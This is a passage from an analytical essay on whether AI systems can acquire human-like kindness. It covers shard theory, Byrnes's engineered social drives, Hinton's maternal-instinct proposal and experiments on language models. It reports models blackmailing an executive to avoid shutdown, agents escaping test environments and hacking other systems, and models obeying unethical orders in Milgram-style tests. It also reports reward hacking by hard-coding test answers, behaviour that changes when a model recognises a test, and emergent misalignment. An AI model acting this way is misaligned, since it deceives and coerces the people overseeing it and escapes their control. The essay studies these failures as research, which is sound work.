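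These are good reasons to think that a human lifetime resembles AI training more than evolution does. But a child begins with reward circuits that evolution shaped, and nobody has a complete account of them. Byrnes tries to provide one in his work on innate drives. People with psychopathy grow up in the same societies as everyone else and presumably learn in broadly the same way, yet many end up with very little concern for others. This suggests that the innate circuits matter a great deal, and a designer can't reproduce them by copying only the learning.

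### Ten bits of selection

Pope regards the differences between kind and cruel people as a reason for optimism, though many people see them as evidence that human value formation is unreliable. His argument uses bits of selection. One bit is the amount of selection needed to pick the better half of a group, and picking the single best member of a group of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. For 1,000 people this is 9.97, or about ten successive halvings.

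Ten bits is very little selection, but it is enough to get from an ordinary person to the most caring person in 1,000. Pope argues that if the process that makes people care were working as well as it could, people would differ very little in how much they care. The large differences suggest that someone who understood the process could make it work better.

Variation does not prove that there is much room for improvement, though. The tallest of 1,000 people is far above average height, but nobody with a human skeleton could grow to ten metres. Selection also has diminishing returns. If caring follows a normal distribution, the most caring of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most caring of a million about 4.9. Doubling the bits of selection, from about 10 to about 20, therefore raises the result by only about half. Pope could fairly reply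 that he wants to understand the causes of caring and redesign them, not select from larger groups of people.

Measurement is a harder problem, because nobody can observe benevolence directly. We would have to select people by something like their donations, their reputation or their answers to a questionnaire. If this measure and benevolence are both normally distributed and have a correlation of *r*, the top scorer among 1,000 people will on average be 3.2*r* standard deviations above the mean in benevolence. If *r* is 0.5, that is 1.6 standard deviations, and about one person in 19 is at least that benevolent. Much of the top score would come from something other than benevolence, such as luck or a wish to be admired.

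The correlation may also fail among the highest scorers. Among ordinary people, those who seem kinder probably are kinder on average, but the person with the highest score may have worked out how to get it. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a group of 1,000 would include about 12 psychopaths. If one of them could fake a better score than anyone else could earn, the search would select him. Stronger selection, from a larger group, would increase this risk because the group is more likely to contain an excellent faker. The same could happen in AI training if rewards depended on how caring the machine appeared.

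Even a perfect measure of how people behave now would not show how much of their apparent benevolence is real concern for others. People live among others who can thank, shame or stop them, so some of what looks like benevolence may be a response to those people. Someone with no equals might keep only the real concern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, draw the opposite conclusion from the same variation. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that engineers want repeatable results, so if natural selection were an engineer trying to produce a species that reliably pursued one outcome, the diversity of human values would be a bad sign.

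Both readings can be correct. Variation in outcomes shows that they depend on something, which is useful if people can identify and control it and dangerous if they can't. Nobody currently knows enough to control it, so Pope's argument supports doing research more than it supports trusting a machine built on the results.

### Genes and learning

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Twin and family studies find genetic influences on moral intuitions, religious belief and vegetarianism, and political values are about 40% heritable. Miller also thought that heritability should fall as children grow up if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and experience shaped everything else. It often rises instead, as it did for helpfulness among the British twins.

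Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though he doubts that genes contain any mathematics. Genes could influence the ability indirectly, through how the relevant parts of the brain first connect or how well they learn. They could affect kindness in the same way. A girl who finds smiles more rewarding than her brother does may become more attached than he does to a friend they spend an afternoon with. The difference could grow as she gets older and chooses more of her own company.

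This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it weakens the hope that a designer could produce the right values just by choosing the right rewards. British parents presumably differ in what they praise and punish, yet this seems to have made little difference to how helpful their twins were at seven. AI developers may have more success because they control a system's rewards much more tightly than parents do, but the evidence from families gives them little reason to expect it.

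### Whether human kindness would carry over to machines

A commenter on Turner and Pope's work objected that many researchers had already thought about why people are kind to one another and concluded that the reasons would not apply to machines. The commenter argued that kindness depends on roughly equal power and also works as a kind of insurance. Healthy people have a reason to support helping the sick because they may fall ill themselves, and the resulting norm may come to protect people who never had any power. A machine that expects never to need such help would lack this reason.

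Pope answered that nobody understands these mechanisms well enough to say whether they would carry over. He noted that no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamic principles can. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that human kindness can't be adapted, but it is also a reason not to be sure that it can.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more detailed case, based on how human kindness may have begun. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict other people's behavior, and used their own brains as a model because other people's brains were so similar. Imagining another person's experience was never fully separate from having one's own, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. A machine starts without a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain some other way.

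They also think that general goodwill grew out of narrower feelings towards allies, lovers and family, because evolution took shortcuts in creatures that could not yet reason well. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved to calculate exactly how closely they were related, and never come to care about outsiders.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all human beings played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that societies were bound to end up valuing everyone equally. They conclude that we can't simply raise an AI like a child, because human culture would affect a different kind of mind differently than it affects human brains.

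Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of this is conjecture, and slaveholders also used Christianity to defend slavery. Engineers may also be able to reproduce on purpose something that first arose by accident. As Pope put it, the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds to build an aeroplane. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers may be able to achieve good values if they have many decades and unlimited chances to try again. Their argument is strongest against the expectation that kindness will emerge by itself in a capable machine. They disagree with Pope mainly about how hard it will be to find and reproduce the right causes before a mistake becomes irreversible.

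### Reflection, and what Turner has changed his mind about

Another objection is that shard theory gives too little weight to deliberate thought. People can decide what kind of person to be and then suppress the impulses that don't fit. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion, one participant argues that the theory describes animals better than adult humans. The participant says it may also describe current language models quite well, but that greater intelligence and more reflection could turn competing impulses into a system that pursues a few goals single-mindedly.

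Shard theory has a partial answer. It predicts that shards capable of planning will take over from the others, according to a list of its main claims in the same discussion. Turner and Pope also expect people to protect the values they already have. Someone who opposes murder would refuse a pill that made her more comfortable with it, because she could foresee the result. But people don't always see such changes coming. The men of Battalion 101 became more comfortable with murder by committing it. And if the shard that plans best takes over, it may not be the kindest one.

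Turner has since withdrawn part of the original case. He explains on his website, TurnTrout, that in 2022 he doubted that AI systems would come to want reward for its own sake. He thought they would form their main goals early in reinforcement learning, before they knew what reward was, much as children come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But children do so partly because they have no thoughts about reward that reinforcement could strengthen. Language models may already have such thoughts, because pre-training includes text about reward.

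He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he once did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. Claude altered it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner distinguishes wanting reward for its own sake from the much more common behaviour of finding unintended ways to score well. For example, a model asked to write a working program may just write in the answers that the tests expect. It need not want reward for its own sake to do this, but it has still learned to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

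## Giving machines human social drives

Shard theory describes how experience could turn a few crude rewards into concern for a friend, but it leaves open which rewards a designer should build in. Steven Byrnes has worked on that question for years. He studies a kind of AI, not yet built, that would learn and plan much as the human brain does. He expects such a system to be ruthless by default, pursuing its rewards without caring about people and lying and cheating whenever that helped.

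### Trusting the drives instead of the goals

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to make such a system safe. Designers could decide exactly what it should want, such as a better solar cell with no catastrophic side effects, and build it to want that. Alternatively, they could work out which innate drives lead people to care about one another, give the system an edited version of those drives, and let it develop its own goals. Their confidence would then come from understanding how the goals arose. Byrnes recommends research on both but is more hopeful about the second, because there is no example of the first in nature.

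In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first consists of large-scale learning algorithms, for instance in the cortex. It starts with no knowledge of the world and learns everything from the look of an apple to the idea of kindness. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds specific evolved reflexes and drives. It supplies the reward function, and the first part learns how to get the rewards.

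Social drives are harder to explain than hunger. Suppose a girl hears that a classmate likes her. Her cortex represents the news as a pattern of activity, but her genes contain no information about this classmate, so the innate part of her brain has no built-in way to interpret the pattern. Yet she feels pleased, so something must connect the cortex to the innate part. Byrnes suggests that when people think about someone else's feelings, they briefly have a faint version of those feelings, which the innate part can detect. He presents the idea as a sketch, so everything he builds on it is also tentative.

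### Four social rewards

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes four rewards that circuits of this kind could produce. The rewards depend on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
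| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's happiness is pleasant and a friend's suffering is unpleasant. This produces compassion. | Approval Reward: a friend's good opinion is pleasant. This produces a desire to be liked and given credit, and eventually pride. |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering is pleasant. This produces spite. | Provocation Reward: upsetting an enemy is pleasant. This produces a desire to pick fights. |

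In simplified form, each reward is *s* × *f*, where *f* is how pleasant the other person's feeling seems (negative if unpleasant) and *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If propaganda convinces a man that his neighbour is an enemy, *s* changes sign. He still responds to other people's feelings, but he may now enjoy suffering that would once have upset him. This could help explain why some of the policemen ordered photographs of the killings in Poland as souvenirs, but not why others shot people despite being horrified.

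### Leaving out spite

Byrnes thinks designers can and should omit the two rewards that concern enemies. The simplest way would be to fix *s* as positive, so that the system never treats anyone as an enemy. He argues that sympathy for the victims and some planning would still be enough for it to stand up to a bully.

A designer can give machines the good human social drives without the bad ones only if the two are separable. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. If so, a designer could set spite to zero and increase compassion, perhaps beyond human levels. But sympathy and approval seem inseparable, because the same circuit produces one or the other depending on the situation.

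Byrnes also warns that if people respond to others' emotions by briefly having them, a system that lacks a major emotion may not respond properly to people who feel it. Designers might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find an engineering substitute. He adds that other pairs of good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

Even a clean separation would remove less of the danger than it seems to. The men at Józefów who shot to avoid looking weak wanted their comrades' approval, and Byrnes would keep that drive. He partly answers this problem by suggesting that designers could choose whose approval the system wants, for example with software that recognises particular people on video. Parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. But a machine that wants a chosen group's approval may also adopt that group's mistakes, so its safety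 would depend heavily on who was in the group and who chose them.

### Sympathy without restraint

Sympathy Reward leads to consequentialist motivation, which means wanting a future outcome and choosing whatever actions bring it about. Here, the desired outcome is for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. An ordinary person can pursue it by cooking a friend dinner. A superintelligence could strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because being switched off would leave less pleasure in the world. Byrnes thinks there are worse possible futures, but he wants people to be free to choose ordinary or adventurous lives.

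In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested that designers could wire a superintelligence to value human happiness. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* recounts Yudkowsky's objection that if the machine recognised happiness by smiling faces, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard rejected the objection. Even if the machine could tell real happiness from a picture, Byrnes's worry would remain, because the people on the heroin drips might really feel pleasure.

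Approval Reward works against this outcome. A child first enjoys the approval of people she admires, then learns to enjoy imagining it, and eventually takes pride in being a certain kind of person. If those people value honesty and respect for others' wishes, she may come to value these in herself. Such pride does not need a real audience. Byrnes notes that people can care how they would look even to a cartoon character, whose approval they could not get by brainwashing it. An agent with this kind of pride might refuse to force pleasure on people because it doesn't want to be the kind of agent that would.

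The desire for approval also has a dangerous form, since a powerful machine could force people to admire it. Byrnes therefore wants the machine to take enough pride in good conduct to restrain both its desire for approval and its sympathy. He reasons that sympathy would override everything else if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak. He expects some intermediate strength to be useful without overriding everything else, but admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

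The right strength might also depend on how powerful the machine is. Suppose it forces pleasure on people whenever *aB* is greater than *P*, where *B* is the pleasure it would produce, *a* is the strength of its sympathy, and *P* is its reluctance to violate their wishes. If *a* is 0.1 and *P* is 100, it holds back as long as *B* is below 1,000. Once it can produce a million units, it goes ahead, although its motives have not changed. This would not happen if its reluctance grew in proportion to the number of people it would wrong, or if no amount of pleasure could outweigh their wishes. Designers would therefore have to choose the right drives and also know how those drives combine at a scale where no human has ever acted.

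A subtler risk is that a machine that respected social norms might gradually change them until people welcomed the heroin. Byrnes replies that a machine with foresight could notice this pattern and object to it. That is possible, but only if the machine's pride depends on the distant effects of its conduct as well as on each separate act.

### Where pride in honesty could come from

Byrnes thinks people come to take pride in things by two routes, which he illustrates with a wine connoisseur called Bob. Bob may become a connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being like them.

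He is wary of the first route for machines. A system that learned honesty by earning someone's approval would get its reward whenever that person believed it was honest. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how one comes across. Such a system might end up flattering and deceiving the people whose approval it is rewarded for.

The second route could start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which might grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes would like to build an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones, but leave the decisions to them. He expects this plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

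His evidence for the second route is largely his own experience. He explains his scrupulous honesty this way, and thinks many good researchers in the field share it. But people often misjudge their own motives, and he admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that he hasn't worked out all the details. He is also unsure whether pride in honesty would last in a machine that nobody could catch lying.

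### Raising an AI in a loving family

Some people hope to avoid all this engineering by raising an AI in a loving human family. Yudkowsky objects in *Detached Lever Fallacy* that kind parents affect a child only through machinery that evolution put in the child's brain. He compares them to a lever in a story about a starship captain, who sees an alien ship pass through asteroids, pulls the lever off its bridge and expects it to work on his own ship.

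His other example is an animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold. The animal needs everything required to grow the coat, plus a way to sense cold and respond to it, even though the cold seems to produce the coat. Yudkowsky concludes that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming one that becomes nice if its parents are kind. A happy childhood would not change the goal of an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

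This argument is more convincing about motives than about knowledge. A general rule can be simpler than a list of special cases, so a capable learner might pick up a great deal about human life without a separate mechanism for each lesson. But an agent can understand kindness without being kind. A confidence trickster, for example, may use a good understanding of other people's feelings to defraud them.

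Jilk and colleagues (2017) made a more careful proposal for AI that imitates the essential computations of the human brain. They argued that basic drives towards social interaction may help such a system develop its abilities as well as make it friendly to people. Designers would install these drives before raising the system in a family, which avoids Yudkowsky's main objection. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), designers could use existing knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the training. The review also warns that a system merely inspired by the brain could lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep.

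Jilk still defends the idea. In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, he proposes raising and educating an AI in a caring environment, much like a human child. One of his co-authors has since concluded that this isn't enough, because human social instincts are hard to reproduce and people often behave badly outside their usual social setting. The history of Battalion 101 supports the second point.

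Byrnes agrees with Jilk and colleagues that the drives must come first. He thinks that raising a system with those drives in a loving family would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. He estimates that a brain-like system could run 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it could have 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversations would take nearly seven months without a break. Running several copies at once would shorten this, but developers who skipped the conversations would still have an advantage. Byrnes suggests that the system could learn mostly from watching videos, which can be sped up, with labels showing which people it should admire.

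Byrnes also expects later experience to matter more than childhood. A brain-like system would keep learning after it left its makers' supervision, much as children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them. In the long run, its conduct would depend on its innate drives and on what worked in the world it encountered. The British twin study is consistent with this, but the Romanian orphanages show that an extreme start can matter, and an AI's early training might be stranger than any human childhood. Byrnes adds that an AI could act irreversibly before it outgrew its early values, or rewrite its own code to make them permanent.

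### Outside the human range

If an AI resembled people in every respect, human behaviour would be direct evidence of how it would behave. Byrnes calls this the easy kind of safety argument and thinks it will not be available. The machine will lack a human body and upbringing, researchers will probably copy human drives incompletely, and they may give the machine ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold.

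They would therefore need a harder argument, which explains how particular drives and experiences combine to produce moral motives and then predicts the result of a new combination. No theory can do this yet. Byrnes suggests we might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. But the remaining 20% of behaviour could include what people do under unusual pressure, and a powerful machine would often be in unusual situations.

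Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on what is known about animals and humans. Byrnes's work does this, but it also shows that human examples can offer little reassurance. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness even among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether seems to have been both brilliant and good, while the physicist William Shockley was brilliant but promoted racist theories. Even if a link existed, Byrnes would hesitate to assume it held far beyond the human range of intelligence.

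### Whom the machine would care about

A machine with human-like sympathy would also need a moral circle, and Byrnes worries that it could be too narrow or too wide. The machine might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or it might spend resources that could have helped people on the supposed welfare of teddy bears.

He thinks humans have innate detectors for one another that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but whether they respond to flies and bees varies between people and cultures. Motives also affect who counts. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people have an incentive to stop thinking of the friend as someone who matters. An AI with Sympathy Reward could learn to do the same, since it would get relief from ignoring suffering as well as from ending it.

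Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning methods to build detectors for human faces and voices. These might work well for people the machine could see and hear, but many of its decisions could affect people represented only as database entries. A landlord who can recognise faces normally has a similar problem if he never learns that the family he is evicting exists.

He would tune the machine to care about people but not animals, reasoning that it would then treat animals as well as people wanted. He notes that people mostly do want animals treated well when it costs them nothing, but industrial farming exists because treating animals well does cost something. If Evan Williams is right that societies are probably committing grave wrongs without knowing it, copying the present human moral circle into a powerful machine could preserve one of them. But if the machine widens the circle for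 itself, people might lose out to beings they have no reason to care about.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI a mother's care for her baby. His proposal is similar to Byrnes's programme but gives far less detail about how to do it. According to Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Hinton expected intelligent AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubted that people could keep such systems submissive. According to Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he said the systems might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

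An AI that could rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. Hinton answered this worry in an October 2026 talk, reported by ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Turner and Pope's opponent of murder refuses a pill for the same kind of reason. The argument makes it plausible that an AI that already cared about people would want to go on caring, but it doesn't show how to make an AI care in the first place. Hinton acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear how to do this technically. In Toronto in 2026, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", as BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports.

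Harrison Dupré doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many women do not bond with their babies immediately, and research suggests that attachment often develops over time. This is a good objection to the idea that designers could transfer a ready-made instinct to a machine. It is a weaker objection to the broader proposal, because attachment that depends on learning could still start from innate drives, and Hinton mentioned that social pressure also leads mothers to care for their children. But if Hinton is right about social pressure, a designer who copied only the instinct would leave out part of what makes mothers reliable.

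Others share Hinton's aim without adopting his model. After AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems in 2026, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel called the models "amoral" rather than evil and said developers needed to make AI care about humanity (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Byrnes sees little need for a separate drive to love. He thinks the engineering principles behind companionate love are not interestingly different from those behind sympathy and approval, so a designer who understood those two would already know the principles that matter.

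His distinction between sympathy and respect for others' wishes also shows a weakness in the comparison with a mother. A good mother makes decisions for her baby because it cannot run its own life, and she expects to stop as the child grows up. People in the care of a superintelligence would never catch up with it. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described people's potential as "full but rather limited", and a machine that took this view might overrule them for their own good. A mother's care is also among the most partial human motives, since she may put her own child ahead of many strangers. A machine would have to feel it for billions of people at once, including people with conflicting interests.

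## Language models and values learned from human text

Byrnes and Hinton hope to build machines with something like the drives that make people care about one another. Today's language models have no such drives and no childhood. They learn about human values from text, and developers then train them to behave like helpful assistants. If that is enough to make a machine benevolent, designers could use the results of human value formation without copying the process.

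### Knowing about kindness, imitating it and caring

A model has the concept of kindness if it can recognise a kind act and explain what makes it kind. Pre-training tends to teach models the concepts of both kindness and cruelty, because a model that couldn't tell comfort from mockery would be bad at predicting the next line of a novel.

Whether a language model imitates kind people depends on who the context suggests is writing. The model will probably continue a text gently if it reads like a nurse's letter, but the same skill produces cruel text when the context reads like a torturer's memoir.

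A model is motivated by kindness if the good of others helps determine what it does. Such a model would look for ways to help that nobody has described, and would keep doing so when an instruction or a reward favored doing otherwise. It need not feel anything to be motivated in this way. In everyday use, it may behave identically to a model that only imitates kindness well, like Kant's shopkeepers, so telling them apart requires a change in conditions.

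### Byrnes's argument for expecting ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes accepts that current language models are not ruthless by default. He argues that this is no reason to expect a kind superintelligence:

1. An AI can accomplish impressive things in two ways, by imitating people who can do them or by searching for actions that bring about some outcome.
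2. An imitator is about as ruthless as the people it imitates.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.
4. Searching for whatever achieves a goal is ruthless unless designers specially prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

Therefore a superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

Byrnes supports the first premise by pointing out that an AI that founded companies and ran them for years could not be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. One commenter asked how anyone could know that there are only two explanations. Another replied that researchers have worked on the problem for decades and have not found a third. That is a fair description of current knowledge, but it doesn't show that no third explanation exists.

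The second premise is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people a model imitates include men like those who served in Battalion 101. Developers also train commercial models to follow instructions, so these models don't purely imitate people. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people and language models received fully unethical instructions from someone delegating a task. The people complied 25 to 40% of the time and the models 58 to 98%. Training to follow instructions may explain the gap. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

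For the third premise, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry with the brains they had in Pleistocene Africa and without anyone to copy, but Byrnes thinks the models would fail to do anything similar. He expects them to be good at imitating someone who has spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, but bad at imitating how that person learned it, at least for a subject that nobody has invented yet. To succeed, the models would have to keep changing as they learned, and something would have to determine which new ideas to keep. He argues that this choice must depend on what the ideas achieve.

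The fourth premise is that such a search can satisfy innocent-sounding aims in harmful ways. A designer may want a machine to treat lying as bad, but if training punishes only the lies that someone detects, the machine may learn that getting caught is bad. A machine that aims to make someone happy may drug them. Byrnes says that engineers who built goal-seeking systems before language models became dominant often saw this kind of behaviour. He doesn't object to ruthless search in a chess program, and he accepts that designers could in principle prevent such ruthlessness, since evolution did so in humans by giving them social instincts.

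His conclusion can hold even if language models keep improving. He thinks current models are incapable of open-ended discovery, which is a risky prediction in a field that changes so quickly. But if someone does make them capable of it, he expects it will be by adding search, and the fourth premise would then apply to those models too.

### Whether human-like aims could survive further training

One commenter noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, and suggested that a system built on imitation might keep human-like aims as it became better at pursuing goals. People also plan and search, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to their innate drives, but a model may have learned a working substitute for those drives from the people it imitates.

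Another commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50%, at least for systems with roughly human abilities. He based this on character training, in which developers reinforce chosen traits such as honesty and could continue doing so for as long as the model learned. The model could also interpret new experiences through its existing values, as people often do, which could strengthen those values.

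Byrnes replies that the early training would become diluted. Suppose a model starts with one unit of early training and adds one unit from its own discoveries every year. After 99 years, the early training is 1% of the total. If developers reserve a tenth of each new unit for character training, early and character training together never fall below a tenth of the total. But their influence need not match their share. If the other nine-tenths reward whatever works, the good character might survive only in situations that resemble the character training.

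Interpreting experience through existing values doesn't always protect those values, as the men of Battalion 101 showed. Neither Byrnes nor his critics can point to an AI that has learned on its own for long enough to show who is right. His argument is a good reason to worry, but it does not establish that ruthlessness is the default.

### Human concepts and new situations

Carlsmith is more hopeful about what models take from human text. Models need to understand concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in training, before developers start to shape their conduct. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure the models' motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it.

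Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training on human judgements has produced systems that often act well on inputs somewhat different from those in training. He complains that pessimists treat each disturbing failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat the many successes as evidence that it is easy. Even when models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly seemed to pursue goals people can understand, such as finishing a task.

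Carlsmith, who disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic, heavily qualifies this. He notes that an agent can understand a concept without being motivated by it. He thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look strange if researchers understood them, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people.

Some models have recognised that an act was wrong and chosen it anyway. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as agents in fictional businesses. SFist's *Alarming Study Suggests Most AI Large-Language Models Resort to Blackmail* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair against him "risky and unethical", then reasoned that it might be the most effective way to force a delay.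 At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn this kind of blackmail from people. Human text contains many examples of politeness and mutual aid, but also of ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. People turn to coercion more readily when power is very unequal and they have few ways out, so a model in a similar position may do the same. This explanation is hard to test because human text contains a precedent for almost any conduct. If it is correct, though, models that imitate people also pick up the human tendency to behave well in ordinary conditions and badly under pressure.

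### Milgram's experiment with a machine as the teacher

Several teams have restaged Milgram's obedience experiment with a language model in the role of the person giving the shocks. In an early version, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the final shock, compared with 26 of 40 people in the Milgram experiment it was based on. The study tested whether a model could predict how people behave, so a high rate of obedience was partly an accurate prediction.

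The same problem affects a more recent experiment by Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues. They ran it 80 times with agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi, and 79% went to 450 volts. Afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes, in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, that they understood and still obeyed. But when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. A model that then gave the final shock may have been accurately imitating how ordinary people behave in accounts of Milgram's experiments. If so, the result would tell us little about how the model acts when nobody asks it to imagine being human.

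Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models on a machine with 12 buttons. A scripted experimenter answered refusals with up to five increasingly insistent prods. Each model went through 30 trials in each of eight conditions. Across all 2,640 trials, the models gave the final shock in 800, or about 30%.

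In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, about 20%. Three of the 11 models accounted for 63 of the 65. One of them, LFM2-24B, gave the final shock in 28 of its 30 trials, while Kimi-K2.5 did not give it in any condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the last button, but this describes each model's most obedient trial better than its average one.

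Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often models obeyed, as they had for Milgram's participants. In half of the conditions, the researchers deleted the model's comments from the record it received on later turns, leaving only whether it had pressed the button or refused. DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in 8 of 120 trials when its comments were kept and in 66 of 120 when they were deleted. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern their record contains. A list of button presses may lead to another press, whereas a record of growing unease may make a refusal more likely. This would explain some of the obedience without any deference to authority. It also matters in practice because developers often shorten an agent's record to save money.

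Social rank also affected how agents behaved in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), where those with lower status were more likely to comply with another agent's unsafe request. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist interviewed in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, thinks models are copying what happens in human conversations.

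If conduct depends on whom a model imitates, asking it to imitate someone kind should help. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) offers some support for this. With no assigned personality, GPT-4o continued to level 29.4 on average before withdrawing from a Milgram-style experiment, but it withdrew at 5.5 when the prompt described it as extremely agreeable. The same instruction had a weaker effect on DeepSeek V3, which withdrew at 24.7 instead of 33.4. However, another user can replace a character that was set by a sentence or two in a prompt.

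Milgram's critics asked whether his participants believed the shocks were real, and a similar question applies to tests of language models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that name a classic psychology experiment with prompts that set the same task without naming it, and finds effects that appear only with the name. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled an armed delivery robot in a virtual world. GPT-5.6 shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 7 of 10 runs, but in only 1 of 10 when the instructions said that the scene was a simulation. Ten runs are very few, but a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

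### When narrow training spoils a character

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to behave badly on one task can change its behavior far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. It told one questioner that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

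Insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the examples presented insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure. The training may have changed what sort of person the model imitates, since hiding security holes in a customer's program is untrustworthy in a way that writing them for a lesson is not. This explanation fits the results well, but according to Nature Asia, it is unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

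The pattern resembles Staub's account of how doing one wrong makes the next easier, though nobody has shown that models share people's desire to keep seeing themselves as good.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) helps to separate knowledge from motivation. It reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty before this training lowered the rate to 24.2% with one version of the adjustment and 20.8% with another. The model apparently still had a usable representation of honesty, but that representation had less influence on what the model wrote than it had before the training.

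The adjusted model also scored higher than the original on a separate honesty test (79.4% and 74.6%, compared with 56.3%). But it still gave misaligned answers at least a fifth of the time, so making it more honest did not restore the rest of its good behavior.

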